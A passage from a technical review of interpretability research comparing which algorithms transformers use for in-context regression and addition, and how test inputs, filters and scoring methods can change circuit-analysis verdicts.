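- The task average is a weighted average of the rules seen in training. Rule *w*⁽ⁱ⁾ gets a weight proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − *w*⁽ⁱ⁾·*x*ⱼ)²/2σ²), so the rules that fit the prompt best count most.

The first four algorithms work for any hidden rule, at least with enough steps. The task average also follows the same steps for every prompt, but it contains a lookup table of training rules and is reliable only for those rules.

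A one-dimensional example shows where the candidates differ. Suppose that training contained only the rules *w* = 1 and *w* = 3, that σ² = λ = 0.25, and that the query is *x* = 2.

| Method | Prediction after (1, 1), (2, 2) | Prediction after (1, 1.8), (2, 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Ridge regression | 1.90 | 3.43 |
| Gradient descent, 4 steps with η = 0.1 | 1.88 | 3.38 |
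| Newton's iteration, 2 rounds from M = 0.1 | 1.88 | 3.38 |
| Task average | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first prompt follows a training rule, and all five predictions are close together, so a network that answered 1.95 could be using any of the five methods. The second prompt follows a new rule, *w* = 1.8, and the task average stays at 2.00 because the nearest training rule is *w* = 1.

Gradient descent and Newton's iteration give identical answers on both prompts. On these prompts, each gradient step halves the remaining error, while each Newton round squares the fraction that remains. If Newton's iteration starts from M = ηI, *k* rounds always give the same ŵ as 2ᵏ gradient steps. The final answer therefore can't distinguish the two algorithms on any input unless one also knows how many steps the network has taken.

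### Comparing predictions and looking for intermediate results

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a 16-layer network's predictions with those of several solvers on eight-dimensional problems. Without noise, the network agreed closely with least squares and much less well with nearest-neighbour methods or a single gradient step. Prompts with fewer than eight examples were the most informative, because many rules fit them perfectly. On these prompts, the network's predictions matched those of the rule with the shortest weight vector. When the answers were noisy, the best match was ridge regression with the optimal λ for that amount of noise.

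The best match also depended on the network's depth. Networks with at least eight layers matched least squares, and those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. One-layer networks were closer to a single gradient step than to the other candidates, but did not match it well.

These comparisons show what the network computes, but not the steps it takes. Least squares gives one answer per prompt, whether a network reaches it by a formula, by Newton's iteration or by many gradient steps. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained small networks, called probes, to recover intermediate results from the activations. The probes could recover Xᵀ*y* at around layer 7 and the least-squares weights at around layer 12, which is the expected order. They recovered Xᵀ*y* much less well from a control network that was trained with the same *w* in every prompt and so had no need to learn from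 the examples.

However, all five candidates can use Xᵀ*y*. Even the task average can, because expanding its squared errors gives *y*ᵀ*y* − 2*w*·Xᵀ*y* + *w*ᵀS*w*. Finding Xᵀ*y* in the network supports the view that it summarises the examples, but does not favour one solver over the others. Swapping the estimated weights between two prompts, as in an interchange intervention, would test whether the network uses those weights.

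### Weights built by hand

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer may be able to run an algorithm even if training never finds the right weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights by comparing trained weights with weights they had designed.

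Starting from ŵ = 0, one gradient step gives ŵ = ηXᵀ*y*, so the prediction for the query *x* is

η [ y₁(*x*₁·*x*) + y₂(*x*₂·*x*) + … ]

The prediction is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the query. An attention head without the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1, can compute this sum. Von Oswald and colleagues set the weights of one such "linear" attention layer by hand and trained another from a random start. After they corrected for a difference in scale that does not affect the output, the trained weights matched the designed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two did equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained and designed layers got worse in a similar way.

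This is stronger evidence than matching predictions because it rules out almost every other method. But a single linear layer can learn little else. Later theory, recounted in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), showed that the best such layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step size for each direction.

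Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step by *x* ← (I − γS)*x*. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so the next step makes more even progress across directions. For five layers, they had to fit a step size and a γ for each layer, and averaging the trained and designed weights now increased the loss. The evidence for five layers is therefore mainly that the network's predictions match those of an algorithm with more adjustable parameters.

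### Counting solver steps by layer

If each layer takes a fixed number of steps, how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer can distinguish gradient descent from Newton's iteration. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a separate output step for each layer of a 12-layer transformer to get that layer's prediction. For each layer, they then looked for the number of solver steps that gave errors most similar to the layer's.

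Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three rounds of Newton's iteration. Every three additional rounds multiplied the matching number of gradient steps by roughly eight, so that number grew exponentially across these layers. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

Fu and colleagues also trained a network on inputs with 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. They chose new directions for every prompt, so no fixed correction could help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these prompts, but the network still matched 21 rounds of Newton's iteration, the same number as before. Together, these results are strong evidence that these networks do not run plain gradient descent.

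These results are weaker evidence for Newton's iteration in particular. Another fast method, BFGS, showed a similar pattern, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that takes the curvature of the error into account. They also proved that a transformer can run *k* Newton rounds in *k* + 8 layers. That construction runs one round per layer, but each trained layer matched three, so the trained network cannot be following it exactly. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction, which uses two linear attention layers per round.

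The two sides are also closer than they first appear. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for the resemblance to Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues summarise it as a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and becomes as fast as Newton's method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) turns to the exact formula and notes that gradient descent replaces its division with repeated multiplication and addition.

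Fu and colleagues' results for an LSTM, which reads the examples one at a time, show that average error can be misleading. The LSTM's average error was about the same as that of five rounds of Newton's method. But when the query repeated an input from the prompt, the LSTM did better on recent examples than on early ones, while five rounds of Newton's method did equally well on both. The LSTM behaved more like online gradient descent, which updates its estimate after each example and partly overwrites what it learned earlier.

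### Behaviour under shifted inputs

Garg and colleagues tested their network on kinds of prompt that it had not seen in training. Exact least squares would have an error of 0 in every row:

| Change to the prompt | Network's error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0006 |
| example inputs vary in only 10 dimensions | 0.0006 |
| example inputs all share one pattern of plus and minus signs | 0.004 |
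| hidden weights three times as large | 0.028 |
| inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

The second and third rows are good evidence against a method that looks for similar examples. The last two show that the network does not perform least squares at every scale, but they do not show that it uses heuristics. An iterative solver with a fixed step size would fail in a similar way, as von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer did. Tripling the inputs makes S nine times as large, so a step size that suited the training data can overshoot.

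Adding noise to the answers was more revealing. The network's error followed that of least squares, including a peak near 20 examples. Ridge regression with the right λ would do better there, so the network shared a characteristic weakness of least squares.

### How many training tasks it takes

Garg and colleagues trained their main network with a new rule in every prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead trained only on prompts from a fixed number of rules, with new inputs and noise each time. The problems had eight dimensions and up to 16 examples.

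In this experiment, the task average has the lowest possible training loss. With up to about 64 rules, the network matched it, and was nearly optimal on the training rules but poor on new ones. As the number of rules grew, the network behaved more like ridge regression. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) rules, it was as good as ridge regression on new rules, where the task average was still much worse, but it was somewhat less accurate than the task average on its own training task.

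Too little training does not seem to explain the change. At 2¹⁵ rules, training included each rule about 3,900 times. Raventós and colleagues also increased the number of training prompts without adding rules. This made the network less like ridge regression at 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ rules, but more like it above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules.

The clearest comparison used rules between two training rules, like *w* = 1.8 in the earlier example. With 32 training rules, the network failed on these in the same way as the task average. With 1,024, it did better than the task average but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. A test on training rules alone would distinguish the candidates less clearly, because the task average approaches ridge regression as the number of rules grows.

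The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, and stronger weight decay lowered it. A smaller network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹², perhaps because it had less room to store rules.

The variety of the rules matters as well as their number. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes later experiments that measured the range of angles the rules covered, and puts the threshold at roughly 120°, or 135° with noisy answers. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) found that diverse enough training lets networks generalise even to regions that had zero probability in training. The split also appears in the simplified mathematical model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), where the test loss rises during training if there are few tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

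### Several strategies in one network

Between the two extremes, a network's predictions can look like a mixture. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied regression and two other tasks. They modelled the network's output as

*p* × (prediction of the memorising method) + (1 − *p*) × (prediction of the general method)

For regression, the memorising method is the task average and the general method is ridge regression. The share *p* depends on a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but requires a more complex solution, and this complexity grows with the number of tasks. With three fitted constants, this model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting.

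At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first behaved like the general method and later like the memorising one. This is the reverse of grokking in modular addition, where memorisation came first. A test early in training may therefore find a general algorithm that has largely disappeared from the network's behaviour by the end. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that, in its setting, networks trained on more than about 7,000 tasks never make this switch. Below that number, the delay before memorisation roughly quadruples each time the distance to 7,000 halves.

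Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found more than two strategies in networks trained on a different task, predicting sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each of the four candidate strategies used either similar chains from training or only the prompt, and was based on the frequencies of either single states or pairs of states.

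Two tests separated the candidate algorithms. The first shuffled the prompt, which destroys the information about which state follows which but leaves the frequency of each state unchanged. The second gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains, as they should be if the network was recalling training chains.

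A weighted average of the four candidates matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights on training chains only, yet the same weights predicted how performance on new chains rose and later declined. This is a much better test than the fit, because a combination of four methods can fit many patterns of predictions. It still concerns only outputs, and a single computation could produce the same average without running four procedures side by side. Park and colleagues also have preliminary evidence from inside the networks. They could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons when the network seemed to be recalling them, but not when it seemed to be using pairs from the prompt.

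*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks in which the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning also helps it appear.

### Whether language models do the same

All these networks were trained on purpose-made prompts, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression results show only that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent. Dai and colleagues (2023) had made the stronger claim that in-context learning in language models amounts to implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training on the examples.

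Among other objections, Shen and colleagues argue that if von Oswald and colleagues' construction were scaled up to the size of LLaMa-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two weight matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMa-7B's actual matrices contain far fewer values close to zero. This difference is weak evidence because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices matter. The same computation in rotated coordinates could have hardly any zeros.

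Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. When they put eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders, the order affected LLaMa-7B's in-context predictions differently from how it affected the predictions of a model fine-tuned on the same examples. The argument also applies to exact least squares, ridge regression and Newton's iteration, which ignore order too. It rules out an exact match, but a model that approximated one of these solvers could still be somewhat sensitive to order.

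In-context learning and fine-tuning also changed LLaMa-7B's output probabilities in different ways. But Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all or selected parts of the model, while the regression studies propose a much smaller model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their tests used language tasks, so a language model might still use something like a regression solver when its prompt consists of numbers.

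## Conflicting verdicts on the same network, with addition as the main case

Researchers could list the candidate methods for regression beforehand, but nobody has such a list for how a language model adds, and researchers have reached opposite verdicts on the same models. Nikankin and colleagues studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), and concluded that they add with a bag of heuristics. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all use the "clock" algorithm known from modular addition.

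### A rough sum and a last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found two kinds of computation side by side in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of held-out sums right. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for all possible answers and wrote these logits as a sum of waves. A wave with a long period raises the logits of all numbers near the right answer. A wave with period 2 raises the logits of every second number, so it separates even answers from odd ones. The most prominent short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

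Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the waves with periods longer than about 10 or the shorter ones:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors were consistent with this split between the layers. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

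Any list of logits can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves proves little by itself. The evidence is that a few waves with short periods stood out. This did not happen when Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights. That network reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% when trained from random weights, but 100% when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings. The periodic codes for numbers therefore seem to come from training on ordinary text.

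Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) found a similar division in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They rewrote the model's activations as features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and traced how features influence one another. For 36 + 59, one path combined "near 36" and "near 60" into a sum near 92, and another combined the last digits 6 and 9 into a sum ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95. These paths are very close to the heuristic machine's band rules and last-digit rules, and Lindsey and colleagues also call the parts heuristics.

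The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 + 1959, because 1959 was the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with a feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which did not match the mechanism they had found.

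### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activations for a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nine values give a number's position on the helix: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each circle.

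A test of the fit replaced GPT-J's real activations for the first number with the fitted helix. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers' helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. The evidence is weakest for the middle step, because they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. They infer the clock method from the MLPs' inputs and outputs, but the "pizza" method would also produce the sum. The pizza method weakens a circle's signal for some differences between the two numbers, which one could check in GPT-J.

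A simplified calculation shows how reading from circles can go wrong. Suppose each circle gives every answer the cosine of its angle from the correct one, and all four count equally. For 47 + 38, the scores are:

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
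| 185 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

Only the straight line can separate 85 from 185. Below 100, the answers most easily confused with the correct one differ from it by 10, and GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among the errors that were 10 too low than among the other errors.

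The clock algorithm turns each circle by the full value of both numbers and has no carry, so failing to find a carry in a network is not evidence that it uses heuristics.

The table also shows how much the rival accounts overlap. The three short circles together have the same effect as a last-digit rule. The circle with period 100 favours numbers near the answer, as a band rule does, but its preference falls off more gradually.

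### One adder for sums, months and weekdays

The clock account fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it probably uses modified methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tests this model further with questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by rotating that circle.

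Distributed alignment search located both inputs just before the MLP in layer 18 and the result just after it. When the researchers swapped the result of a month question into a plain addition problem, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The swap never made a month more probable. Circles with periods up to 100 would explain the extra 100, because 14 and 114 fall at the same points on them.

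28 neurons, 0.2% of that MLP, perform most of this computation. Zeroing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One of the two neurons in the period-2 group responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other responds only to two even numbers.

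The rule "even plus even is even" is a heuristic that covers a quarter of all sums. But together, the groups place the sum on the same six circles for every input, as a general algorithm would. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit both as a general algorithm and as parallel computations that are ambiguous in isolation.

### Which claims conflict

Much of the disagreement is therefore about scale. Nikankin and colleagues describe heuristics that include remainders and ranges, which short and long waves pick out, respectively. They regard Fourier features as a partial view of this mechanism.

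Claims of generality can also refer to different parts of a model. *All for One* (2025) identifies a general-purpose subgraph that carries the numbers to the last position and handles sums of two or three numbers, written in symbols or in phrases such as "the sum of 3 and 4". Naganna and colleagues note that this subgraph fails on word problems and code, whereas the heuristic neurons they studied are used for all these formats. Both findings can be right if the route to the last position depends on the format but the calculation there does not.

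The two accounts still conflict over what the neurons in later layers do. In the heuristic account, thousands of these neurons each contribute separate evidence about the answer, while in the clock account they only read a sum that earlier layers have computed. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 fits both accounts, because it could estimate the range from the two input numbers or read it from the sum.

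One could settle this by changing the sum's helix just after the model computes it, leaving the two original numbers unchanged, and recording the later neurons. Their activity should follow the new sum if it depends on the sum, and stay the same if it depends on the original numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* includes the first half of this experiment. Setting the circles in layer 18 to a different sum shifted Llama's answers to that sum, but only when the signal was made ten times stronger than normal, so the model may also reach its answers by other routes.

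*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) narrows down where these routes could run in Llama-3-8B. Replacing the activations at the last position after layer 16 with those from another addition problem always made the model give that problem's answer. Switching off all attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, so by then the last position holds all the information needed for the answer. That information could be the sum, the two numbers being added, or both, so the result does not decide between the accounts.

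The accounts also differ on last digits. Lindsey and colleagues describe a memorised addition table, with separate entries for pairs such as 6 and 9, while a clock uses one formula for all pairs. They studied a different model, so both descriptions may be correct. Their method may also be biased towards finding tables, because it extracts features that are each active on few inputs, which could split a smooth rotation into separate entries. Damaging whatever the model uses for 6 + 9 should impair only sums with those last digits if the model uses a table, but other sums too if it uses a rotation.

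The same test can support either view of a network, depending on which problems it uses. Yan found directions in Llama-3-8B's activations that change one digit of the answer, for example from 423 to 453. Directions for the last digit worked on problems whose tens digits had the same sum as in the problems used to find them, but mostly failed on others. Testing only problems that share this sum would suggest a general digit variable, while testing across different sums would suggest a separate rule for each. Yan then showed that a suitable rotation made the directions work on problems with a different sum, while random rotations did not. This would be explained if the model represents numbers on circles, because on a circle with period 100 the step from 23 to 27 points in a different direction from the step from 83 to 87.

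On balance, I think the evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum with a shared procedure, at least for numbers up to 100, and then turns the sum into an answer through a step that is less well understood.

### Simplified copies that match only on familiar inputs

A fitted helix or a circuit of 28 neurons is a simplified copy of the network, and researchers usually check such copies on the kind of input they used to build them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified copies on other kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and measured how accurately the networks predicted closing brackets. The networks were perfect on familiar nesting patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper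 nesting.

The networks seemed to use a sensible algorithm in which the first layer works out the depth at each position and the second uses it to find the most recent unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second step by keeping only the strongest few dimensions of the vectors that the attention head compares. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but differed considerably on new ones. With eight, it still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the network needed on harder strings.

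Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified copy matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper strings. Someone who studied only the copies could have underestimated or overestimated how general the network was.

The same problem appeared in networks trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head that helps repeat earlier words left 75% of the correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a likely reason: a network can represent an easy feature much more strongly than a hard one. In its example, keeping the two strongest dimensions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the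 hard one stayed at chance unless at least four were kept.

### What opposed results can mean

Two tests can disagree about the same network without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Tests on longer inputs show where a method works. Swaps test what a part of the network computes, and removal tests whether the network needs it. The length of an explanation measures how much one must write to account for a given set of inputs.

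| Opposed results | What they can mean | Documented network | Experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps succeed, but extrapolation fails | A later step fails, the algorithm has a limited range, or the swaps covered only familiar inputs | Nearest case: Llama-3.1-8B on months | Repeat the swaps on inputs the network gets wrong |
| Swaps succeed, but removal does nothing | The alignment map joined unrelated directions, or another part takes over | Llama-3.1-8B, the carry in two-digit sums | Swap the whole subspace, then remove it together with possible backups |
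| Removal is gentle, but extrapolation succeeds | The algorithm has several copies, later parts compensate, or familiar inputs do not need the removed part | No clean case known; nearest: Friedman and colleagues' bracket networks | Repeat the removal on the unfamiliar inputs, and remove suspected copies together |
| The explanation is short, but covers few inputs | It describes an algorithm with a limited range, a heuristic, or one part of a larger method | GPT-J's helix for numbers below 100 | Apply the explanation unchanged to new inputs and count what has to be added |

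The researchers have already run the deciding experiment on questions about months. Llama often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When the researchers moved its internal result from such failed questions into plain addition problems, Llama gave the correct total, 30 in this example, in 63% of cases. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month, so a test based only on final answers would have wrongly attributed the error to the addition.

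The removal test by Sutter and colleagues suggests that the map for the carry combined unrelated directions, though self-repair could have hidden some of the damage from the removal.

The helix explanation of GPT-J's addition is short, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the way the model represents numbers changes sharply at 100. The periods 2, 5 and 10 still stood out when they analysed all numbers from 0 to 360, so part of the explanation may carry over. GPT-J has a fairly general method if one extra rule for the hundreds accounts for the rest. But if every hundred needs its own fit, the explanation will grow with the range of numbers, as a list of heuristics does.

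## How the choice of test inputs can decide the verdict

Whether the helix account of GPT-J appears to describe a general method depends on how far above 100 the researchers test it. Every test in the earlier sections has the same problem, because each can favour an algorithm or a table for the same network, depending on the inputs.

### One machine, two verdicts

Suppose an adding machine uses two methods. If both numbers are below 100, it looks up their sum in a table. Otherwise it adds column by column, carrying as needed, however long the numbers are. The table covers 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs of small numbers. The other 1,000 pairs weren't in the training data, so the machine guesses their sums.

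The carry step doesn't run on small sums, so swapping the carry out of the last column works only if both sums are large, meaning that each includes a number of 100 or more. Suppose a share *w* of the test sums is large, the tester draws base and source independently, and only swaps that should change the answer count. The swapping score is then

IIA = *w* × *w* = *w*²

The tester can set this score by choosing the largest number to include:

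| Largest number in the test | Share of large sums, *w* | Swapping score, *w*² |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 315 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 999 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The score also depends on how the tester pairs the sums. If the source always comes from the same region as the base, the score is *w* instead of *w*², which doubles the score in the second row. If every pair combines a large sum with a small one, the score is 0. Sorting the inputs by which swaps work would reveal the two regions, but a sample of 200 sums up to 999 would contain only about two small ones.

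The other tests swing just as far:

| Test | Both numbers below 100 | At least one number from 100 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sums missing from training | close to 0% | 100% |
| Sums that fail when the carry is fixed at zero | none beyond the usual errors | 45% |
| Length of the explanation | 72,000 bits for 9,000 sums | just over 500 bits for 990,000 sums |

Testing on numbers with more than three digits would also give 100%, so an extrapolation test would not detect the table. In the regression experiments, the number of training tasks changed which method the network learned, but here only the test inputs change.

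### Choices that researchers make routinely

Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, to reduce noise. Li and colleagues did the same to separate failures of the explanation from failures at the task. Both reasons are sensible, but the filter biases any test based on answers towards finding an algorithm, because a heuristic gives the same answer as the correct procedure whenever it is right. In the hybrid machine, the filter would remove every wrong guess, and wrong guesses are the only visible sign of the table. The rules that get 92% of random 20-digit sums right would score 100% on the filtered prompts.

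The effect depends on how much the filter removes. Li and colleagues' filter removed only about 0.3% of inputs, but a study limited to the subtractions that Pythia-6.9B gets right would exclude 96% of the task.

Nikankin and colleagues also kept only problems whose numbers and answers are single tokens. This makes a finding of heuristics more likely, because a limited set of rules can cover such a short range and no problem tests whether the model can repeat a step over many columns of digits. But a narrow range can also make the evidence for an algorithm look stronger than it is, as it may have done with the helix.

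The size of the swap also matters. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, simplified a small image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then compared it with the original while swapping unit values between images. The two networks gave the same answer 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Small swaps often leave the answer unchanged, so they favour whatever explanation the researcher is testing.

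Averaging over random inputs also favours the proposed explanation if the hard cases are rare, as with long carries in addition.

### Circuit scores that change with the method

With everything outside it ablated, the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scored the same circuit again with small changes to the method:

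- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole attention heads, gave much higher scores. In one version the median was well over 100%.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the scores.
- Using activations from another prompt, instead of an average, tended to lower them too.
- Prompts that gave the names in the order BABA scored higher than those with the order ABBA.

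The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives 100%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The original study divided the averages, which also gave the lower score for the real circuit.

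Which circuit counts as correct can also depend on how the test removes a connection. The paper describes a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test the circuit does not need the connection, but setting the value to zero erases the positions, so by that test it does.

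Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extremes mostly to dividing by the full model's preference for the right answer. When that preference is slight, a small difference between circuit and model becomes a huge percentage. An extreme percentage on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit fails there, unless the difference before division is also large.

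The prompts also affect which circuit researchers find. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject–verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the two groups had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses redundant algorithms for one task.

Differences in connections don't establish that a network uses different methods for different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found in five Pythia models with tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found only with tokens of one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The same analysis detected two methods in small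 networks trained to follow two different rules. Testing each circuit on the prompts used to find the others is therefore better than comparing connections. For circuits that depend too much on one data set, *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data.

### What observation cannot reveal

All these choices assume that researchers can intervene in the network or change its inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows how little researchers can establish in an audit if they only observe the network on familiar inputs.

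Their images contain three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it points to the left one of the other two digits, and otherwise to the right one. The network has to classify the chosen digit as below 5 or at least 5. In the observed images, every digit from 5 up is red and every smaller one is green, so reading the colour works as well as reading the shape.

Networks trained on such images were right on 100% of new images of the same kind, but they had learned to rely on colour. The explanation that they relied on shape gave the wrong prediction of their answers on 52% of edited images. Each edit changed the colour or size of one digit, or two such features at once.

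More images of the same kind would not have helped. For each digit, four rules fit the observations: the network may respond to shape, to colour, only to both together, or to either. This gives 4³ = 64 candidate explanations, and the two that differ most disagree on about 72% of the edits, averaged over images. Any explanation an auditor reports must be wrong about at least half of those edits for one of the two, so its error can be 36% or more however many images the auditor has seen. That bound is for the worst network that fits the observations, and an auditor who guessed "colour" would have been right about these particular networks.

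Adding a few counterexamples to the training data removes the limit. When one digit in ten had the wrong colour for its size, ordinary image classifiers learned to use the shape. With enough training images, their error on images edited to change one feature fell from 50% to 3%.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also propose a way to choose the edits. At each step, the auditor makes an edit on which the remaining candidates disagree and drops those that predicted the result incorrectly. At most six edits were enough to determine how a network would respond to any edit of up to two features. This guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is correct.

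To see what happens when every candidate explanation is wrong, they built networks whose output ignored the unit that was supposed to represent the first digit. All 64 candidates predicted that flipping this unit would change which digit the network used. The method tests only where candidates disagree, so it never checked this prediction, and it accepted a wrong explanation every time the test included changes to internal units. Twenty random interventions revealed the error in 93% of cases.

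### Looking at the score before the test is over

Choosing each test based on earlier results also causes a statistical problem. Suppose 80% of swaps work in the long run, and a researcher checks the score after 10, 20 and 30 swaps, stopping as soon as it reaches 90%. The chance of reaching 90% at one of these checks is about 42%. If the researcher had planned to check only once, after 100 swaps, the chance would have been below 1%.

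Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the average after *n* tests is within *b*ₙ of the true average at every *n*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

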